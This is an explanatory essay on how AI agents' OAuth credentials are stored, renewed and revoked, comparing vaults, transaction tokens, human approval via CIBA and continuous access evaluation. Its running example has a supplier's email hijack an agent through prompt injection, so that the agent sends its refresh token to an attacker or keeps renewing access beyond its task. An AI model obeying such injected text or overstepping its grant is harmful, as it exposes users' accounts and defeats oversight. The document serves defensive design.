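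Transaction tokens narrow access further, to a single operation. Suppose the agent asks the company's accounting service to record a payment of €480, and that service passes the work through four internal services. If all four received the agent's access token, a thief who found it in any of their logs could start a new payment for a different amount. Kasselman and colleagues instead have the accounting service exchange the access token for a transaction token as soon as the request arrives. The transaction token contains the amount, the identities involved, details of the caller such as its network address, and a unique identifier. The internal services accept it only for this payment. It usually expires quickly, and changing the amount makes it invalid.

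A request may also pass between companies. In an example from the IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), Alice authorises an agent to book a business trip. Her employer issues a credential that names her as the user and the agent as acting for her. Other issuers turn this credential into an access token for the booking company, and then into a transaction token for a tool inside that company. The transaction token still names Alice, so the tool can check her permissions.

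Transaction tokens don't limit what an agent can start. The accounting service creates one only after accepting the agent's ordinary access token, so a hijacked agent can request another payment and cause the service to create another transaction token for it.

### Whether a vault solves the refresh problem

A vault protects the refresh token from theft through the agent. A prompt injection can't make the harness reveal a token it never received, and malware on the agent's machine won't find the token in a file. A vault should also prevent the collisions that logged Codex users out, because separate copies of an agent no longer refresh the same token themselves.

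In the earlier example, Ana's first agent gave the second a copy of its refresh token at half past nine. AgentCore prevents this by storing tokens separately for each agent and user. If the second agent has its own identity, it needs Ana's consent, which she can give only before ten.

But the agent can still get a new access token whenever it requests one, even though it no longer holds the refresh token. AgentCore checks the agent, the user and the requested scopes, which stay the same when a supplier's email hijacks the agent at 10:20 or when the invoices are finished at three. Keycard, another service that issues credentials to agents, works similarly. According to its *Revoke access* documentation, once a user approves access, Keycard keeps issuing credentials without asking again until somebody revokes the grant.

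With Token Vault, a product from the login company Auth0, an application can keep getting new Google access tokens while Google's refresh token stays in the vault. The application holds an Auth0 refresh token, which Auth0 exchanges for the Google access tokens. Developers have to turn off rotation of the Auth0 refresh token to use this exchange, so they lose the theft detection that rotation provides. Auth0 suggests using DPoP to tie its own tokens to a private key instead.

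A vault also puts many users' refresh tokens in one place, as Drift did before thieves took its customers' tokens in 2025. In *Token Vault Privileged Worker*, Lal (2026) warns companies against building such a store themselves, because one leaked credential could expose every user's outside accounts. Auth0 sells the alternative, a vault run by a specialist, but the warning is fair because a specialist can probably protect the store better than most companies. But a break-in at the specialist could affect many companies at once.

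Zenity's research on AgentCore showed that a program with permission to call the vault can request tokens normally, so an intruder may not need to break in.

### Limits, approvals, keys and logs

Vault providers offer several ways to limit this damage. AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* explains how an administrator can choose which agents may use which stored connections. This keeps the invoice agent away from the company's code repositories, but the limit applies to the agent and not to the task. A company could get closer to a per-task limit by creating a new agent identity for each job and deleting it afterwards. Ana would then have to consent for each new identity, which is reasonable at the start of a six-hour job but tedious for a two-minute one.

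Auth0's Privileged Worker is for agents that run when no user is signed in. To get a token for Ana's mailbox, the program signs a request that identifies her and gives a reason for the access. According to Auth0's *Privileged Worker Token Exchange with Token Vault*, the request is valid for at most 60 seconds and must come from an approved network address. Auth0 also rejects repeated requests. Lal adds that each worker's credential covers at most five connections and 20 scopes, so a thief can't use it to get every token in the vault.

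The address check could have blocked requests like those the Drift thieves sent through Tor. But neither cap limits the number of users, and the worker itself supplies the user's ID, so an intruder on an approved server could request Google tokens for one user after another. Lal writes that no raw refresh token leaves Auth0, but according to Auth0's documentation from the feature's beta, a worker can request refresh tokens as well as access tokens. A company should disable or refuse such requests if it can, since giving a worker refresh tokens removes the vault's main benefit.

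Requiring a person's approval before the vault releases a token would stop a hijacked agent from renewing its access silently. AgentCore has an option that starts a new consent process even if the vault already holds a token. However, the program requesting the token sets this option, so an attacker who controls that program can leave it out. The rule is reliable only if it is enforced in the vault or the issuer. Ana's company might let the vault release tokens for reading mail automatically but require approval for tokens that allow sending it. After ten, the agent could keep reading invoices while its replies to suppliers waited for approval.

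AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* says customers can also control the key that encrypts their stored tokens. An intruder who copies the encrypted data can't read it without this key, and customers can disable the key in an emergency. Encryption gives little protection against a hijacked agent, because the vault decrypts tokens to answer the agent's requests as usual. Disabling the key would also interrupt every other agent that relies on it, and Google would still accept the access tokens already handed out.

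Logs help people detect and investigate misuse. AgentCore records each operation, and Auth0 records which worker acted, for which user and for what stated reason. The worker writes that reason itself, so a hijacked worker can put "monthly invoices" on every request. The number and timing of requests are better evidence. If the invoice agent normally requests seven mailbox tokens a day and then requests 300 in one night, somebody should investigate.

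Kasselman and colleagues require audit logs that reveal tampering and let services subscribe to security notices from one another. If Ana's login service reported that her account had been disabled, a subscribed vault would have to discard her cached tokens. But finishing the invoices would not trigger a notice.

### Disconnecting an account

If Ana's colleague sees something odd at eleven, the vault determines who can disconnect the mailbox and what happens to the tokens.

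| Vault | Who can disconnect the account | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Auth0 Token Vault | The signed-in user | Auth0 deletes its stored tokens but doesn't revoke them at the outside service |
| Google's auth manager | An administrator, for one user or for everyone | Google removes the user's authorisation, or disables or deletes the whole connection |
| Composio | Anyone with the project's API key | Composio stops using the account and keeps a record; revocation at the outside service is optional |

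Auth0's *Delete a connected account by ID* lets signed-in users delete their own connections, which works for Ana at nine but not while she is away. Auth0's *Connected Accounts for Token Vault* warns that a refresh token removed from the vault can still produce new access tokens if somebody has copied it elsewhere, so the company has to revoke it separately at Google.

Google Cloud's *gcloud agent-identity auth-providers revoke-authorization* documents a command for Google's auth manager that cuts off a single named user. Ana's colleague could ask an administrator to run it, which would not affect anyone else's agents. An administrator who suspects a wider problem can disable the whole connection and turn it back on later. Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Identity auth providers* says an administrator can restore a connection within 30 days of deleting it. This helps after a mistake, but an intruder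 with the same administrative role could restore it too.

Composio connects agents to outside applications. Composio's *Delete a connected account* describes an option that also revokes the account's credentials at the outside service. Without that option, Composio only marks the account as deleted and stops using it. This may be enough for a routine change of tools, but after a suspected theft the credentials should be revoked, because the thief may be using a copy that never passes through Composio.

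## Where the systems differ: who may renew an agent's access

OAuth, AWS, SPIFFE, macaroons and token vaults can all limit the use of a stolen access token to an hour or less. They differ more in who can get the next token and whether anyone else has to agree first. For Ana's job, the right to renew could belong to the agent itself, its harness or host machine, a vault, a supervising agent, or a person. To compare these options, suppose that each uses one-hour bearer tokens and that Ana's grant ends at three. The renewals then fall at ten, eleven, noon, one and two, all after she becomes unreachable.

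### Five holders

Letting the model handle its own refresh token takes the least work, and it happens by default if the token is in a file the agent can read. The best argument for this is that the model has the most information about the job. It can request storage access only when it has results to save, and let the mailbox token lapse after the last invoice. After ten, it renews whenever it needs to. But if a supplier's email hijacks the agent at 10:20, the misled model also decides whether to continue, and it can send the refresh token to the attacker. Kasselman and colleagues rule this out by forbidding the model access to credentials. The model can still help by telling the harness when it has finished with a service.

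The harness renews tokens with ordinary code, which works the same way whatever the emails contain. It also starts and ends the job, so it can revoke its refresh token when the work is done. If it runs on a cloud machine with an AWS role, or gets its identity from SPIRE, it may not need to store a long-lived secret. After ten, the harness renews on schedule and the invoices get done, but it would also renew for a hijacked agent, which would then keep its access until three.

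A vault keeps the refresh token away from every program that reads untrusted text. It also lets Ana's colleague cut the agent off at eleven from one place, without hunting for copies of a token on several machines. If nobody intervenes, the vault supplies tokens all afternoon, much as the harness would.

A supervising agent could review the work before each renewal, at any hour, and judge situations that no rule covers. For example, if the first agent had opened 40 invoices and then searched the mailbox for "password reset", the supervisor could refuse its eleven o'clock renewal. However, if the supervisor is also a language model, the same prompt injection may mislead it. Reading the harness's list of tool calls is safer than reading the first agent's own summary, though even the list may contain text from the attacker. A hijacked supervisor could also renew access for every agent it oversees.

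The case for asking Ana is that the authority is hers, and only she can say whether she still wants the work done. But she is away from her desk at ten o'clock, so the renewal fails and the agent stops after one hour of a six-hour job. If the harness had asked at 9:48, while she was still there, the agent could have worked until 10:48. A named colleague could keep the job going if they are available for every renewal and know enough about the invoices to refuse when something looks wrong.

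### Four failures

| Who holds the refresh right | Someone copies the access token | Someone takes over the harness | The agent pursues the wrong task | Ana is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Works for up to an hour; the refresh token may leak too | Attacker can renew until three | Agent renews until three | Work continues |
| Harness or host machine | Works for up to an hour; a refresh token stored nearby may leak too | Attacker can renew until three, or until removed if renewal works only from that machine | Harness renews until three | Work continues |
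| Vault | Works for up to an hour | Attacker can request tokens until the vault or an administrator cuts the harness off | Vault supplies tokens until three | Work continues |
| Supervising agent | Works for up to an hour | Ends at the next renewal if the supervisor detects it | Ends at the next renewal if the supervisor detects it | Work continues if the supervisor agrees |
| Ana or a named approver | Works for up to an hour | Ends at the next renewal if the person refuses | Ends at the next renewal if the person refuses | Work stops unless another approver answers |

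A copied access token works until it expires, no matter who can renew it. Tying the token to a private key would help in all five cases, unless the thief also got the key. However, a thief who reads a log of the model's context might find both the access token and the refresh token if the model handles renewal, but only the access token if a vault does.

Taking over the harness is more serious. An attacker who finds an OAuth refresh token there at 10:20 can copy it to another computer and keep renewing access until 3:00, even if the company shuts the harness down at 11:00. If the token is in a vault, or renewal works only from the host machine, shutting the harness down ends the renewals and leaves the attacker with at most an hour of access. A supervisor or human approver could end the access sooner, but the attacker may control what they see and could send a request that looks normal, such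 as "continue the November invoices."

While the job is open, none of the automatic checks described earlier detects an agent that has gone wrong, whether the harness, a vault or a macaroon discharge renews its access. Supervisors and people might detect it, but they can also refuse to renew access for an agent that is doing exactly what Ana wanted.

A company can avoid some of these weaknesses by having one party hold the token and another decide whether it can be used. For example, a vault could hold the refresh token but release an access token only after a supervisor agrees. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that does something similar for single operations. The user approves a standard description of the operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches it. The agent never holds the credentials and can't reuse the approval for something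 else.

### Renewing without asking

Kasselman and colleagues want agents' credentials to renew automatically, so that short lifetimes don't cause outages. Manual renewal would be impractical, because with 15-minute tokens, 100 agents like Ana's, each using two services, would need 4,600 renewals in six hours. Each renewal also lets the issuer repeat its checks on the agent's software and machine.

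Watson points out that users notice when an application that works in the background, such as a travel planner that reads a calendar, loses its access. Watson suggests that this may have discouraged services from offering time-limited grants at all. If expiry causes too much trouble, people may choose permanent access instead.

The objection to automatic renewal is that it can turn a short-lived token into standing access. If nobody intervenes, 24 fifteen-minute tokens in a row allow the same actions as one six-hour token. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for authority that becomes stale or excessive as the work changes. A call valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, after several handovers and a change of instructions. They found that the Model Context Protocol with OAuth and Amazon's Bedrock Agents both have substantial support for expiry,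 but that in both, "expiry is measured in clock time, not task state."

The two sides are partly talking about different credentials. Automatic renewal does little harm for a credential that only proves identity, such as a SPIFFE certificate. Automatically renewing access to Ana's mailbox can do more harm, because each new token lets the agent read her mail for another hour.

Even then, a fresh decision doesn't have to involve a person. Surapani and colleagues list facts that could inform it, including the state of the work, the time of the last approval and the number of calls so far. An issuer with this information could renew the mailbox token at eleven because 60 invoices remained, and refuse at two because the agent had finished. However, Surapani and colleagues consider such task-aware checks an unresolved problem, and existing OAuth issuers normally don't have this information. Many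 companies therefore have to choose between renewing access without a relevant check and asking a person.

Surapani and colleagues warn that people get tired of repeated requests for approval and respond with broad "remember my approval" grants, which restore the standing access that the requests were supposed to prevent.

### What people do when an agent keeps asking

The evidence so far is mostly about prompts to approve an agent's actions rather than to renew its credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

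In a more informative, controlled test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If Ana had to approve every 15-minute token for two services, she would get 46 renewal prompts in six hours.

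The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own work. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That result is reasonable evidence that a supervising model can catch things people miss, although judging one dangerous command is easier than judging whether an hour of bookkeeping has gone wrong.

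Fatigue doesn't explain everything. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How the assistant got permission | Average number of prompts | Out-of-task prompts that people approved |
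|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model screened the actions first | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw fewer prompts than people who decided on everything, but approved more of the out-of-task actions. So fewer prompts didn't make people more careful here. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, and this group saw prompts only for actions they had marked "ask". Some of the seven actions were also ones that many users would welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

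In the group with the screening model, the model referred all seven out-of-task actions to the person, who approved nearly half of them. A supervisor that detects a problem but can only refer it to a person may achieve little. It probably needs the power to refuse a renewal itself.

Scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes for open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, but approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects.

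Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. Some users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the user trusts. On an hourly renewal prompt, such an option would let the agent keep its access for the rest of the grant without asking again.

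A long record of approvals is also weak evidence of consent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. An issuer should therefore still ask Ana to approve each renewal, even if she approved the last ten.

Asking users for fewer, broader approvals may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, but they do seem to read it. At nine, Ana could approve a plan to read invoices and save results until three, with automatic renewal until then. Surapani and colleagues similarly propose varying the check with the risk. Reading would need only a narrow token, but payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would need a person's approval each time. Each prompt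 would show the exact action and the sources that influenced it, and the person could accept, refuse or narrow the request.

### Asking Ana on her phone

Suppose the agent finds at eleven that it has to reply to a supplier, and the company requires Ana's approval for that. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, lets an application ask for approval through a separate device. The specification, by Fernandez, describes these steps:

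1. The harness proves its identity to the issuer and sends a request that identifies Ana and the permission it wants. It can include a short message for her to see.
2. The issuer checks the request and returns a request number with an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example.
3. The issuer contacts Ana, typically through her phone, where she proves who she is and accepts or refuses.
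4. The harness asks the issuer for the result, waiting at least five seconds between attempts unless the issuer sets another interval. The issuer can also be set up to notify the harness.
5. If Ana accepts, the issuer returns an access token and possibly a refresh token. If she hasn't accepted, it returns an error and no token.

The issuer should therefore treat Ana's silence as a refusal. It shouldn't infer from her earlier approvals that she would have agreed, because an attacker could then get access by asking while she was away. The agent can keep reading invoices with its current token, and it can save the reply as a draft.

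If the unanswered request was for a renewal, the issuer should let the current token expire but keep the grant, so that Ana can resume the job when she returns. She and the company could also agree on a fallback at nine o'clock. For example, the issuer might renew access to the invoice folder without her but let access to the rest of the mailbox lapse.

The harness shouldn't keep resending a request that expires after two minutes. It could send Ana 120 of them between eleven and three, and she might approve the last one just to stop the notifications. The harness can instead request a longer expiry time, which the issuer may accept. But if Ana sees the request at 2:50, the supplier may have written again since eleven, so the issuer should show her when the agent made the request and what it would send.

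CIBA wasn't designed for a user who, like Ana, is away from the computer that caused the prompt. Its short message is meant to appear on both the computer and the phone so that the user can match the two. An issuer can also require a secret user code to block unwanted prompts. Fernandez forbids applications from storing the code, so the harness would have to get it from Ana before it could prompt her. An issuer that wants to reach absent users has to accept requests without the code and block unwanted prompts some other way.

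To send the request to Ana's colleague instead, the company would need a separate rule that lets the colleague decide for Ana. A CIBA request is for the access of the user it identifies, so the colleague would normally be approving access to their own mailbox. If the company wants a new decision for every renewal, the issuer must also leave out the refresh token in step 5. Otherwise, one approval could let the agent renew its access for the rest of the day.

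### Longer tokens and live signals

The alternative is to issue longer-lived tokens and cancel them when something goes wrong. Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, does this with continuous access evaluation (CAE). CAE is based on the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security notices between services, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), CAE became generally available in January 2022.

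With CAE, a service such as Exchange Online subscribes to notices from Entra ID. The triggers Microsoft lists include an administrator disabling an account or revoking a token, and a user changing their password. In Microsoft's early description, the service then responds to the user's next request by telling the application to get a new token from Entra ID. Entra ID gives the longer tokens only to applications that can handle this response.

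| | Ordinary Entra ID token | Token with CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lifetime | 60–90 minutes | Up to 28 hours |
| When a service stops accepting it after a serious event | When it expires | Almost immediately, with delays of up to 15 minutes |
| If the notice doesn't arrive | No difference | It works until it expires |
| If the application can't renew it | Access ends within 60–90 minutes | Access can continue for up to 28 hours |

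Microsoft illustrates the advantage with its Azure DevOps service. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the service might take up to an hour to detect a deleted user account. With CAE, Microsoft aims for a response in near real time, and the service enforces rules about network addresses instantly. Graslie argues in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that a long-lived token that a service can reject at any moment is safer than a short-lived one that nobody can stop until its next refresh.

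That is right as long as the notice arrives. Suppose Ana's mailbox is on Exchange Online and her agent gets a 28-hour token at nine. The agent doesn't need to renew the token during the job, so an outage at Entra ID wouldn't interrupt it. If her colleague revokes the agent's access at 11:05, Exchange should reject the token by 11:20. An ordinary one-hour token renewed at eleven would work until noon despite the revocation. But if the notice gets lost, the 28-hour token works until one o'clock the next afternoon, almost 26 hours after the revocation.

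If the agent can't reach the issuer to renew its access at noon, it loses that access and the invoices are delayed, even though the work should continue. A lost live signal instead leaves the agent with access that should have ended.

How reliable would the notices have to be? If somebody revokes access at a random moment in a token's life, a one-hour token works for another 30 minutes on average. A 28-hour token works for 15 minutes if the notice takes the longest time Microsoft gives, or for 14 hours (840 minutes) on average if the notice never arrives. If *p* is the chance of losing a notice, the two averages are equal when:

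15(1 − *p*) + 840*p* = 30

This gives *p* = 15/825, or about 1.8%, so the longer token is better on average if fewer than about one notice in 55 gets lost. If notices arrived instantly, the limit would be about one in 28. A large provider connecting its own services can probably keep losses well below that, but a small company's new tool server might not subscribe to the notices at all.

*Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), from Office 365 for IT Pros, has a similar reservation. It accepts Microsoft's case for 28-hour tokens only if all applications support the system. Support is uneven even in Microsoft's own products. Graslie notes that Outlook and Teams handle the rejection on all platforms, but Office in the browser doesn't.

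Combining signals with short-lived tokens is probably safest for agents. A signal would usually end access within minutes, and if it got lost, the token would still expire within the hour. However, short-lived tokens need more frequent renewal and carry a risk of outages that longer-lived tokens avoid.

Like most renewal checks, the notices don't respond to the end of a task. Entra ID might not send one after a prompt injection either, unless the agent's activity made Ana's account look risky.

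### Where existing OAuth is enough

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that OAuth 2.1 already works well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and the user is present. For example, if an employee asks an agent to look something up in an internal tool and the access token expires, the employee can log in again. A central issuer can also apply one company policy to many tools, which reduces the number of consent pages.

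OAuth may fall short when an agent crosses organisations, works with a lot of autonomy, continues without its user, or acts for several people at once. Ana's job fits OAuth well until ten, at least for her company's own services. After that, the agent works without her, and if an outside provider hosts the mailbox or the storage, it also crosses organisations. South also warns that as agents multiply, users may face thousands of authorization requests and approve them by reflex. Granting broad permissions in advance avoids these requests but gives agents more access than they need.

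Renewal is harder still when a team shares an agent. Suppose five people in the finance department give instructions to one agent in a chat channel, and only two of them are allowed to see payroll. When the agent's access expires, it isn't obvious whose permission should renew it, or whether the new token should cover payroll. South found no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

Agents that operate a browser avoid these controls. If Ana's agent did the invoices by clicking through web pages where she was already logged in, it wouldn't need an OAuth token for the mailbox. Its access would last as long as her browser session, however short-lived the company's tokens were.
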